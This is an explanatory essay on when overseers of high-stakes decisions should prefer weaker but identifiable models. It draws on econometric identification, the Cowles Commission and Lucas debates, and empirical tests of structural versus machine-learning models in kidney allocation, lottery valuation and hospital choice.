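# When overseers should accept weaker but identifiable models for safety-critical decisions

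## What is an identifiable model, and what could make a weaker one worth having?

Hospitals, regulators and AI laboratories use statistical models to make or check high-stakes decisions. Often nobody can follow how the most accurate model works, while an outsider can determine and check how a somewhat less accurate one works. Choosing between them is now a practical problem in machine learning and AI governance, and economists have argued over a version of it for about eighty years.

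A current example comes from transplant medicine. In the United States, organ procurement organisations offer each kidney from a deceased donor to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority. Some kidneys are refused so many times that they deteriorate before anyone accepts them, and in 2023 nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered were never transplanted. An organisation can bypass the queue for a kidney that looks hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients at the front, so it needs to predict accurately which kidneys will be hard to place. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built several models to predict whether a kidney would be accepted within 100 offers. On 21,574 kidneys held back for testing, XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was right 81.5% of the time. A single decision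 tree, which a clinician can read from top to bottom as a series of thresholds on the donor's test results, was right 78.8% of the time, or on about 580 fewer kidneys.

Whoever chooses between these two models is an overseer, meaning a person, body or AI system that approves, blocks or checks high-stakes decisions, or chooses the model that does. The decision tree is the weaker model because it makes more errors than the best available one under the conditions it was built on. This narrow definition doesn't cover how either model would perform if transplant policy changed. It also measures errors against past decisions, which Pollack and colleagues warn against treating as the truth. If transplant centres used to refuse good kidneys for bad reasons, a model can score better by reproducing those mistakes more closely.

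### What identification means

In econometrics, identifiability concerns what data could reveal, not whether someone can recognise or understand a model. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), which surveys more than two dozen uses of the term, defines it using φ, everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal, and θ, the quantity of interest. Two different values of θ are observationally equivalent if some φ is compatible with both. θ is identified if, under the model's assumptions, no two different values are observationally equivalent. Because the definition already assumes unlimited data, more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification.

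The textbook illustration is a market for a single good. Suppose that an analyst observes a price of 20 and a quantity of 60, day after day. That point lies where the demand curve (how much buyers want at each price) crosses the supply curve (how much sellers offer). Endlessly many pairs of curves cross there. Here are three of them, with the quantity that each pair implies if the government puts a tax of 4 per unit on sellers:

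| Demand | Supply | Quantity now | Quantity after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 80 − P | Q = 40 + P | 60 | 58 |
| Q = 100 − 2P | Q = 20 + 2P | 60 | 56 |
| Q = 180 − 6P | Q = 6P − 60 | 60 | 48 |

All three fit the observations perfectly, but the fall in sales is six times as large in the last row as in the first. The effect of the tax is a counterfactual, meaning what would happen under a policy nobody has tried. We could not determine it by observing the same price and quantity for a thousand more days.

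When supply and demand both shift, the observed prices and quantities scatter, and a line fitted through them need not match either curve. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, explained that whether the line is closer to the demand curve or the supply curve depends on which curve shifts more. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, imagines a researcher who finds that price and quantity rise together, adds many control variables, gets the same result, and concludes that higher prices increase sales. The controls do not help, because buyers and sellers respond to price differently, so there is no single "effect of price on quantity" to find.

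What does help is an outside event that moves one curve and leaves the other alone. Take the middle row of the table as the truth, and let supply also depend on the weather, W:

Demand: Q = 100 − 2P

Supply: Q = 20 + 2P + 10W

With W at 0, the market settles at a price of 20 and a quantity of 60. When W rises to 4, sellers offer 40 more units at any price, and the market moves to a price of 10 and a quantity of 80. Demand has not changed, so both points lie on the same demand curve, and its slope is (80 − 60) / (10 − 20) = −2. This rules out the other two demand curves in the table.

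The weather identifies the slope of demand but not the slope of supply, because the curve Q = 40 + P + 7.5W fits both points, and every other point that the weather could produce, as well as the true supply curve does. The effect of the tax depends on both slopes. To identify the slope of supply, the analyst would need something that moves demand alone, such as buyers' income. Since a model can be identified in one part and not in another, an overseer should check whether the particular quantity behind a decision is identified.

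Solving the two equations for price and quantity gives P = 20 − 2.5W and Q = 60 + 5W. Economists call this pair the reduced form, meaning the relation between outcomes and outside conditions that a structure produces. The demand and supply equations are the structural model. Their parameters describe how buyers and sellers behave and should hold when policy changes. Someone who only wants to forecast tomorrow's price from tomorrow's weather needs only the reduced form. A flexible predictor, such as a random forest or a neural network, could learn it from past data without modelling buyers or sellers. But the tax would change the relation, and we can't work out how from the reduced form alone.

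All of this assumes that weather does not shift demand. Suppose fine weather also brings out shoppers, so each unit of W adds 2 units to demand. The same two points then imply a slope of −1.2 instead of −2, and the analyst cannot tell from the prices and quantities which figure is right.

The assumption is easier to defend in some markets than in others. *The Fulton Fish Market* (Graddy, 2006) applied the method to whiting sold in New York over 111 days in 1991 and 1992, using storms at sea as the event that moves supply. In a plain regression, a 1% higher price went with 0.54% lower sales. Using only the price variation explained by storms doubled the figure to 1.08%. Adding controls for the day of the week and for weather on shore, which might keep shoppers at home, raised it to 1.22%. The storm-based estimate is much less precise than the plain regression's, with a standard error of 0.48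 against 0.18, so the data do not firmly rule out the smaller estimate.

The assumption looks worse in other settings. *Rain, rain, go away* (Mellon, 2025) reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 ways weather could violate it. If one study uses rain to shift voter turnout and another uses it to shift incomes, each suggests a way rain could affect outcomes that the other has ruled out by assumption. Identification always depends on assumptions of this kind. As Lewbel notes, even a randomised experiment must assume, for instance, that participants do not drop out selectively or influence one another.

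### Identified, interpretable and auditable

An identified quantity can come from a model that no one can read. A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to follow how inputs lead to outputs; Pollack and colleagues use the word only for models whose predictions come from explicit if-then rules. Interpretability differs from explaining a complex model after the fact. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes popular explanation tools that fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case, and reports the criticism that such approximations don't fully capture the complex model. A model is auditable if an outsider can check whether it does what its owner claims.

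Each of these properties can occur without the others, though people often assume they go together. Suppose every hospital patient who receives drug A also receives drug B, and the pair lowers a risk score by 4 points. An equation that assigns all 4 points to A fits the records exactly as well as one that assigns them all to B or splits them evenly. Anyone can read these equations, but the hospital cannot use them to predict what would happen if it stopped giving drug B, because the records do not identify the separate coefficients. Outsiders also cannot audit even a simple equation if a vendor keeps it and the records secret.

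Now suppose that the hospital assigns a drug by coin flip. The drug's average effect is identified because it equals the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated patients. To estimate it more precisely, the analysts might use a random forest to predict each patient's outcome with and without the drug, and then average the differences. The effect is still identified, even though nobody can follow the forest's workings. Haile stresses that identification does not depend on the choice of estimator. Whether outsiders can audit the estimate depends on their access to the trial records.

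The XGBoost kidney model is only auditable. It is opaque, and nobody has shown that its internal parameters represent causes, but it can be tested. Pollack and colleagues found that it was 85.3% accurate on kidneys where two simpler models confidently agreed, and about 65% accurate where only one of them was confident. An outsider with the model and the data could repeat that comparison, run other tests, and log every recommendation for later review.

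Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that EU law requires to explain an automated decision often does not hold the evidence needed to reconstruct it.

### The case for the weaker model

The argument for accepting a weaker model, stated in full, has five premises:

1. The accuracy lost is small.
2. Conditions will change.
3. The weaker model's structure is right.
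4. Someone will inspect the model and act on what they find.
5. No combination of the two models does better.

An overseer does not always need all five. Changing conditions and a correct structure belong together, since together they would let a structural model overtake a better predictor. Inspection is a separate benefit, and it can help even if nothing changes. The accuracy loss is what the overseer gives up for either benefit, unless a combination of the two models is available that avoids it.

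The loss in accuracy from using an identifiable model varies a good deal. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, and holds that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. The kidney data are of that type and still show a gap of 2.7 percentage points. A mid-1990s project on pneumonia found a larger gap, measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks reached 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors. On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

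Change matters because the stronger model, by definition, makes fewer errors in familiar conditions, where cases come from the same population and follow the same rules as the data the model was built on. There are hints that a model that is accurate in such conditions can also be fragile. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), XGBoost outscored a readable model of hospital patients' risk of falling, but the weight it put on each input shifted more when the researchers moved the cut-offs for labelling a patient as high-risk. This suggests instability, but does not show that the readable model would predict better in another hospital. Even when conditions change, a structural model helps only if its structure is right. An analyst who wrongly assumes that weather does not affect demand will use the wrong slope to forecast the effect of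 a tax, and will not find the error just because the model is clear.

The pneumonia team chose the weaker model because they could inspect it. They had found one dangerous error in what their models had learned and knew ways to correct it in the neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other errors might need correcting. For kidneys, Pollack and colleagues point out that experts could review 113 readable rules instead of 21,574 separate cases. As a trial, they had an AI agent compare the rules with published research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight diverts otherwise promising kidneys from the normal queue when the donor's creatinine, a marker of kidney injury, was very high, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys do not necessarily do worse after transplant.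 The trial shows that a reviewer can raise specific objections to readable rules, but it would take a fuller clinical review to establish whether those objections are correct.

The last premise fails in the kidney case. Pollack and colleagues also built a system that applies readable rules wherever the evidence for them is strong and passes the remaining 6.5% of kidneys to XGBoost. It was right 80.2% of the time, which recovers about half of the accuracy lost by using the single tree instead of XGBoost. Another approach is to keep the complex model and add explanations of its outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a complex model and 0.900 for an interpretable one, and finds that the complex model with explanations loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. A hospital would find it hard to choose between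 XGBoost and the single tree alone, but when the combined system is also available, the single tree has little advantage beyond its simplicity.

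## Why did economists argue that a worse predictor can be the better guide to policy?

A model can predict well while the conditions that produced its data persist, but many policies change those conditions. From the 1940s, several economists linked to the Cowles Commission, a research institute then based in Chicago, argued that accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

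Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, illustrated the point in 1944 with a car. Someone who drives it repeatedly along a flat, dry road can learn very precisely how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal, which is enough to drive at a chosen speed. But the relation may fail as soon as some part of the engine changes, and the driver will not know why, although the laws of friction and heat will still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. He also noticed that a relation can fit past data well without being autonomous. Economists often find that they can fit the past with fewer variables than theory suggests, because some of the variables happened not to change. Omitting those variables does not reduce accuracy until one of them changes.

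Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, used similar reasoning against a book by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell. They had measured the length, timing and size of business cycles in many economic series, without equations for how consumers or firms behave. Koopmans compared this to Kepler finding regularities in the motion of the planets, which Newton later explained with a law covering all matter. He doubted that economists should wait for someone to explain their regularities in the same way. They cannot experiment on a whole economy as physicists can on falling objects, but they already know something about what consumers and firms want, and he thought they should use that knowledge from the start.

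Koopmans was especially concerned about reliability. A regularity in economic data usually results from several behavioural relations operating at once, and it is sure to last only as long as they all do. Suppose there are ten, each with a 95% chance of surviving the next decade, independently of the others. The chance that all ten survive is only about 60%. If one changes, an economist who has estimated them separately can replace it and keep the other nine. An economist who knows only the regularity has what Koopmans called "an instrument of unknown reliability", and cannot use it to assess a new policy. He admitted that the results of the theoretical approach depend on hypotheses that often cannot be tested with the same data.

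### A monopolist, a tax and a price cap

How much structure does an adviser need? Jacob Marschak, another Cowles economist, argued in 1953 that it depends on the policy, and used the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. To put numbers on it, suppose that buyers will take q units at a price of p = 20 − q, that each unit costs 4 to make, and that the tax is t per unit. The monopolist's profit is

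(20 − q − 4 − t) × q

This is largest when 16 − t − 2q = 0, so the monopolist produces

q = 8 − 0.5t

An adviser who has seen an output of 7 at a tax of 2, and 6 at a tax of 4, can draw a straight line through the two points and correctly predict an output of 5 at a tax of 6. The adviser does not need to know the demand curve or the cost, or even that the seller is a monopolist.

Now suppose the government wants to drop the tax and cap the price at 10. Without a tax or a cap, the monopolist would charge 12 and sell 8 units. Under the cap, it cannot raise the price by holding back output, and each unit still brings in more than it costs. It therefore sells all 10 units that buyers want at that price.

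Nobody could work this out from past taxes and outputs alone. Those records fit equally well with a demand curve of p = 24 − q and a unit cost of 8, in which case the cap would raise output to 14. They also fit p = 18 − q and a unit cost of 2, in which case the monopolist would charge 10 anyway and the cap would change nothing. If demand is a straight line, the records determine its slope and the gap between its highest price and the unit cost, which is 16 in all three cases, but not the highest price or the unit cost separately.

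Records of prices would help the adviser. The monopolist charges 13 at a tax of 2 and 14 at a tax of 4. Both points lie on the demand curve because the tax does not affect what buyers want. Storms at sea can be used to estimate the demand for fish for the same reason. The line through the two points is p = 20 − q. The adviser still has to assume that demand remains linear down to a price of 10, which is lower than any recorded price.

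In this market, a worse predictor can be the better guide. Suppose one adviser has fitted the relation between tax and output perfectly. Another has the right cost but has estimated demand slightly wrongly, as p = 20.4 − q. As long as the government changes only the tax, the first adviser's forecasts are exact and the second's are always 0.2 units too high. When the government imposes the cap, the second adviser predicts 10.4 units, which is 0.4 too many. The first adviser's formula has no term for a cap, so with the tax at zero it predicts 8 units, which is 2 too few.

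The second adviser does not need a complete model either. A rough estimate of the cost is enough, because any cost below 10 leads to the same output under the cap. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, uses the name Marschak's Maxim for the general advice to estimate only what the decision needs. Many decisions depend on some combination of structural parameters, which is often much easier to identify than each parameter separately.

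### The Lucas critique

Marschak's monopolist does not have to think about the future, but most people and firms act on what they expect, and a new policy can change their expectations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas used this point to attack the large economic models that governments were using to compare policies.

Lucas accepted that these models forecast well over short periods, but he pointed out that forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating the equations often and correcting for recent errors. This works even if the forecaster doesn't know why the relationships are drifting, so short-run accuracy achieved this way is not evidence that the model can predict the long-run effects of a policy. The same is true of any predictor whose owner keeps it accurate by retraining it every month.

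His most famous example is the Phillips curve. Years of high inflation had tended to be years of low unemployment and high output, and many economists concluded that a government could have permanently higher output if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which this conclusion is wrong even though the curve fits the data. Each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, demand for its product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which is not. The seller has to guess, and across the whole economy the guesses add up to

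output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their product has become relatively more valuable. θ is τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level.

Suppose that β is 1, that the two variances are equal, so θ is 0.5, and that people have long expected inflation of 2%. An economist studying this period will find that output above trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. When inflation was 4%, output was 1% above trend. A government relying on this equation would expect inflation of 6% to keep output 2% above trend permanently. But once people expect 6%, that rate no longer surprises them and output returns to trend. The equation is then 0.5 × inflation − 3. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic and triples σ², θ falls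 to 0.25, because sellers learn that a rise in their own price is probably part of a general one. An inflation surprise of a given size then raises output by half as much as before.

A second example is a US tax credit for business investment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms treat any tax change as permanent. But governments often use such a credit as a temporary boost, which gives firms that expect it to end a reason to buy equipment sooner. Lucas considered a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five years. He calculated that it would increase the amount of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, although he thought the true ratio was probably somewhat lower because firms take time to adjust.

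Lucas proposed instead to model people's objectives and how they form expectations, and then work out how they would behave under a new rule. He thought this was possible only if people know and understand the rule. If a government acts unpredictably, an analyst cannot tell what people expect, and a structural model will not help. His argument also does not show how much behaviour will change in a particular case. Many Keynesian economists accepted the logic but thought it explained little of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

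### The case against structural models

Critics have argued since at least 1960 that the assumptions behind structural models usually are wrong, or that nobody can tell.

In 1980 Christopher Sims called the restrictions that economists used to identify large models of the economy "incredible", meaning that nobody really believed them. Most resembled the assumption that storms affect the supply of fish but not the demand. Sims added that taking expectations seriously, as Lucas had urged, makes such restrictions even harder to defend. For example, a restaurant owner who hears that a storm is coming may buy extra fish today, so the storm affects demand too. Sims preferred vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables and impose few restrictions. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, reports that these described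 economic data more accurately than the Cowles models had, but that their results were hard to interpret and often looked like a black box to outsiders.

Structural models also had a poor record. Even Heckman, one of their leading defenders, wrote in 1999 that economists had found few stable structural parameters, and that by the mid-1960s they widely saw the Cowles programme as an intellectual success but an empirical failure. In his 2010 paper he called some published estimates of how taxes and wages affect labour supply absurd. Estimates often changed considerably when researchers altered an assumption about the shape of a curve or the distribution of something they could not observe. This record is a serious problem for the argument from Haavelmo to Lucas, which favours structural models only if their parameters stay the same when policy changes.

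Many economists turned instead to randomised trials and natural experiments, in which a policy reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke named this movement the credibility revolution in 2010. These methods appeal mainly because readers can see where the answer comes from. If a lottery allocates places on a training course, anyone can compare the later earnings of winners and losers and judge whether the lottery was fair. A structural model of the course might need assumptions about how people value leisure, what they know about future wages and how they discount the future. Heckman concedes that heavy computation often makes such models less transparent and harder to replicate. An overseer may therefore find a structural model difficult to audit even when it is identified.

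The critics' hardest point is that a model can be difficult to test before the policy takes effect. As in the monopoly example, rival models can fit the records equally well and differ only in what they predict for the new policy. Better data can settle the matter beforehand in simple cases, but in more complicated ones an analyst may have to choose by assumption and discover a mistake only after the policy has taken effect. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, identify two assumptions behind most such work in labour economics, namely that the analyst knows what people are trying to achieve and that people choose the best way to achieve it. Economists, including some who pioneered the approach, have become more doubtful about both.

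### How the structural economists replied

Michael Keane answered in 2010 that studies without an explicit model also depend on strong assumptions, which go unstated. Heckman makes the same complaint and applies it even to randomised trials. People who dislike risk may refuse to join a trial, so its result may not hold for them. Keane is right that explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but they can still be false, so his answer to Sims is incomplete.

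Kenneth Wolpin's 2013 book *The Limits of Inference without Theory* makes a stronger reply. If nobody has tried a policy, there is no treated group to compare with an untreated one, so any forecast of its effect must rely on some theory of how people will respond. *Causality and Econometrics* (Heckman and Pinto, 2022) separates four tasks: measuring what an existing policy did, explaining how it did it, forecasting what it would do elsewhere, and forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried anywhere. With a good trial, researchers can do the first with very little theory. But a trial of a training course in one city does not show what the course would do in a city with fewer jobs, let alone what a wage subsidy would do.

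Heckman also disputes that the poor record is reason to reject the whole approach. He argues that researchers had often failed to check their structural models against data from before the programme began, and that models that pass such checks come close to experimental results.

Structural work also became unpopular for practical reasons. In a comment on Keane's paper, John Rust wrote that such work had almost disappeared from most of the top-ranked US economics departments, including MIT, Princeton, Harvard, Berkeley and Chicago. He agreed with Keane that an important reason was its difficulty, since it requires command of theory, statistics, data and institutions. A regulator would need staff with the same skills to check a structural model that a company submits, though this difficulty does not make the method wrong. Galiani and Pantano note that Rust later became more guarded about the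 approach.

### Estimating one number instead of a whole model

Some economists use theory to work out which number a decision depends on, then measure it with a trial or natural experiment. Raj Chetty surveyed this work in 2009 and called such numbers sufficient statistics.

The competitive market in the previous section gives a simple example. There, a tax of 4 per unit would lower sales by 2, 4 or 12 units, depending on which pair of curves was right. Suppose that the government wants to know how much the tax costs society in lost trades. In a competitive market with straight curves and no effects on third parties, the loss is

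½ × tax × fall in sales

This comes to 4, 8 or 24. A government that has tried the tax in one region can measure the fall in sales there and use the formula from theory to calculate the loss, without separating demand from supply.

The method has a narrower scope than a full structural model and is most reliable for changes close to those already observed. For example, the fall in sales after a small tax would not be enough to predict the effect of a price cap. In *Slutsky meets Marschak*, Weyl (2009) studies which policy effects an analyst can forecast from such local measurements. He argues that standard methods suit this task poorly because they either have very demanding data requirements or assume a lot of structure.

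Galiani and Pantano use examples from labour economics to show that some questions require more modelling than others. A researcher who wants to know how wages affect working hours needs only a wage change that happened for unrelated reasons. To predict how people would respond to a new income tax with several brackets and sudden jumps in what they owe, the researcher may need a full model of how they weigh income against leisure.

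### Decisions that need only a prediction

All these economists were studying policies meant to change an outcome. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer pointed out that many important decisions do not depend on changing the outcome. They called these decisions prediction policy problems, and illustrated the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is, because the umbrella will not affect the weather.

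Write x for the action, y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a little more x on the payoff is

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x)

The first term is the direct value of the action, holding the outcome fixed. An umbrella is worth a lot in the rain and nothing in the sun, so we need a prediction of y to estimate this term. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, and to estimate it we need a causal estimate, ∂y/∂x, which is zero for the umbrella. For the rain dance, the first term is the cost of the dancers, which is the same in any weather, so the decision depends on ∂y/∂x.

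If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A more accurate forecast leads to better choices, whether or not anyone understands how the forecaster produced it. A barometer is fine for this purpose, even though moving its needle would not change the weather. The person with the umbrella does rely on one causal fact, that umbrellas keep people dry, but he does not need data to establish it.

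Kleinberg and his colleagues applied the idea to hip and knee replacements for older Americans. The operation is expensive and requires months of painful recovery before it does much good, so a patient likely to die within the year from other causes bears most of the burden for little benefit. A doctor can use a prediction of survival to avoid such operations without knowing what causes the deaths.

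### Which oversight decisions need structure

Much routine oversight resembles the umbrella problem. A hospital may have to decide which scans a radiologist should read first, or a company may have to decide which of an AI system's outputs a person should check. The reading order does not affect whether a scan shows a tumour. While conditions stay familiar, structure does not improve such decisions, so the overseer should prefer the more accurate model unless being able to inspect the weaker one justifies the extra errors. This changes if the people under review learn what triggers a check and adapt to it.

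The kidney decision from the previous section involves both prediction and causation. XGBoost and the decision tree both predict whether transplant centres would keep refusing a kidney. But bypassing the queue helps only if it gets the kidney transplanted sooner, which is a causal question that the difference in accuracy between the two models doesn't help answer. An organ procurement organisation could learn more from a trial that bypasses the queue for a random half of the kidneys that look hard to place.

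When an overseer wants to adjust something that has varied before, an identified effect is usually enough. Suppose a safety regulator has inspected factories between one and four times a year and is considering inspecting all of them three times. If it chose the past frequencies at random, it can compare accident rates. If it inspected dangerous factories more often, a flexible predictor will probably associate inspections with accidents, and the regulator could wrongly conclude that inspections do harm. The regulator needs variation in inspections that is unrelated to danger, but not a full model of how factories make decisions.

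The case for a structural model is strongest when the rule is new. A regulator that plans to replace inspections with a fine for each accident is in the same position as the government with the price cap. Its records contain no fines, so a model that predicts accidents very well under inspections may be badly wrong under fines. Even then, a pilot in a few regions may be cheaper and more convincing than a structural model, if the regulator has time and a failed pilot would do little damage. Where a pilot would be too slow or too dangerous, the regulator has to rely on some theory of how factories weigh fines against the cost of safety. It should follow Marschak and ask for evidence on that trade-off, instead of a model of everything factories do.

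## Do structural models predict better when conditions change?

Haavelmo, Marschak and Lucas relied mostly on theory and invented examples to argue that a structural model should hold up better than a fitted relation when conditions change. Economists can test this claim by fitting both kinds of model to data from one setting and comparing their forecasts in another. In the tests so far, structural models have clearly predicted better only for some kinds of change, and some of their forecasts have been poor.

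### Completeness, restrictiveness and portability

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) sets out three properties on which economists can compare their models with flexible predictors.

Completeness measures how much of the achievable accuracy a model captures in familiar conditions. Some error is unavoidable, because people who face the same choice do different things. The measure therefore places the model between a naive rule and the best rule that anyone could build from the same inputs:

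completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

If the naive rule has an error of 10, the model 7 and the best possible rule 6, the model is 75% complete. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error exactly, so researchers often substitute a flexible predictor's error. By this standard, economic models are almost complete at predicting what sure payment people consider as good as a simple lottery, but they fall far short of flexible predictors at predicting how often people choose each of two lotteries. One well-known model of how people learn in repeated games was only about 30% complete on the game that researchers tested.

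A model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To measure a model's restrictiveness, researchers generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the model to each one, and divide its average error by that of a naive rule. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the naive rule. A good fit to real behaviour is better evidence that a model's structure is right if the model is restrictive than if it is flexible.

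Portability is how well a model fitted in one setting predicts in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measure it by transfer error, a model's error on data from a setting it was not trained on. Some settings are harder to predict than others, so they also calculate

normalised transfer error = error of the model fitted elsewhere / lowest error of any compared model fitted to the new setting itself

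A normalised transfer error of 1 means that a model fitted elsewhere predicts as well as the best locally fitted model. If a model fitted in one city misses by $6 in another, where the best locally fitted model misses by $4, its normalised transfer error is 1.5.

### Valuing lotteries in new groups of people

Andrews and colleagues collected data on 44 groups of subjects from 14 earlier papers. The subjects had looked at lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $10, and named the sure payment they would find equally attractive. Each model predicted that payment from the prizes and their probabilities.

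They compared two economic models with two flexible predictors, a random forest and kernel regression. One economic model, expected utility theory, has one parameter here, which represents how much people dislike risk. The other, prospect theory, has four, which allow for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. Both economic models are structural in a modest sense, since their parameters represent preferences and perceptions.

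When the researchers trained and tested the models on the same group, both flexible predictors beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

The researchers then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for every possible pair. The normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. If a new group resembles a random draw from the same population of groups, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the model's error on that group. Both models transfer almost perfectly in the best cases, but the forest does much worse in the bad ones. An overseer who cares mainly about avoiding large errors would prefer prospect theory here, despite its slightly lower accuracy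 within a group.

The data fit poorly with the natural explanation that the forest is more flexible and had learned quirks of the people it was trained on. According to Liang, prospect theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes, so it is quite flexible itself. Also, one of the 14 papers tested people in 30 countries on the same 27 lotteries (one country's subjects saw only 23 of them). When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on these 30 groups alone, the ranges of raw transfer error were practically identical for all the methods, although a smaller gap remained on the normalised measure.

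The forest's problem was mostly new lotteries, and much less new people. An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose that everyone in one group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. An expected utility model in which z dollars are worth z^a to a person fits this if

3^a = ½ × 10^a

which makes a about 0.58. A decision tree fits it too, by predicting $3 for every lottery. In a second group, people value the same lottery at $4. Both models predict $3, and both are wrong by $1.

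Now offer people a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and suppose that they value it at $11. The expected utility model predicts

(0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58)^(1/0.58) ≈ 10.9

The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize. A random forest has the same weakness because it averages the outcomes of past cases, so its prediction can never be above the highest of them.

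Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift. In the second group, the cases were the same but people responded to them differently. The structural model had no advantage there because its parameter was wrong for the new people. This limits what an overseer can take from the Lucas critique, since a structural model can be relied on after behaviour changes only if it represents whatever caused the change, as Lucas's own model did with expected inflation.

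The example also shows that a model can be readable without having the structure needed to predict well in new conditions. A tree that always predicts $3 is very easy to read, but it fails completely on the new lottery. The expected utility model does well because it includes an assumption about how people's views of different lotteries are related.

### Where patients go when their hospital closes

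Laboratory lotteries differ greatly from most decisions overseers make. *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) reports a more realistic test. The researchers work at the US Federal Trade Commission, which reviews hospital mergers and needs to know where patients would go if one hospital were no longer available. An earthquake in Los Angeles, tornadoes in Georgia and Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy in New York had suddenly closed a total of six hospitals while leaving most of the surrounding area intact. The researchers fitted several models to admissions from before each disaster and used them to predict patients' choices afterwards.

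The econometric model assumes that patients weigh each hospital's quality against travel time, and that the weights depend on things like age and illness. The machine-learning models had no data on travel time, but their data included each patient's postcode, so they could learn where people from that postcode tended to go.

The six closures were a real change of conditions, and the flexible machine-learning models still predicted better than the econometric model. Averaged over the closures, the best machine-learning models predicted 46% of choices correctly, compared with 40% for the econometric model and 29% for a naive rule that predicted everyone would choose the most popular hospital.

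But many of these patients would have gone to another hospital anyway, so the closure did not affect them. The researchers therefore grouped patients by the share of similar people who had used the closed hospital. Where that share was below 10%, the random forest and a boosted-tree model made 24% more correct predictions than the econometric model. Where it was above 30%, they made 12% more.

The largest disruption was in rural Georgia, where Sumter Regional Hospital had treated half of all patients in its area. Among patients there with at least a 50% chance of using it, the random forest made 1% fewer correct predictions than the econometric model, and the boosted trees made 4% to 5% fewer. This reversal is small and comes from a single hospital, so the steady shrinking of the machine learning models' lead across all six closures is better evidence.

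The lead shrinks because of how the machine-learning models handle a closure. Suppose that 50% of a group of similar patients used hospital A, 30% used B and 20% used C. If A closes, the model scales up the other shares in proportion, to 60% for B and 40% for C. It therefore predicts what A's patients will do from the choices of patients who went elsewhere, and the more popular A was, the fewer of those patients there are. In the extreme case, a single decision tree gave 538 of the Sumter patients a 100% chance of going to the closed hospital, which left no other shares to scale up. The econometric model also redistributes each patient's probabilities in proportion, but it can estimate how travel affects choice using patients from all over the area.

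The researchers checked whether the econometric model predicted better simply because it was less detailed. They refitted the random forest with larger groups of patients, which makes it smoother, and it did no better for the patients most affected. This suggests that the assumption about travel time itself helped. In the mixture of all the models that would have predicted best at Sumter, the econometric model had a weight of 11% on held-back data from before the tornado and about half afterwards.

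The models ranked similarly on held-back data from before the disasters and on data from afterwards, with the random forest and boosted trees at the top both times. An overseer who expects a moderate change can therefore learn something from a standard accuracy test, but at Sumter such a test would have greatly understated the econometric model's value.

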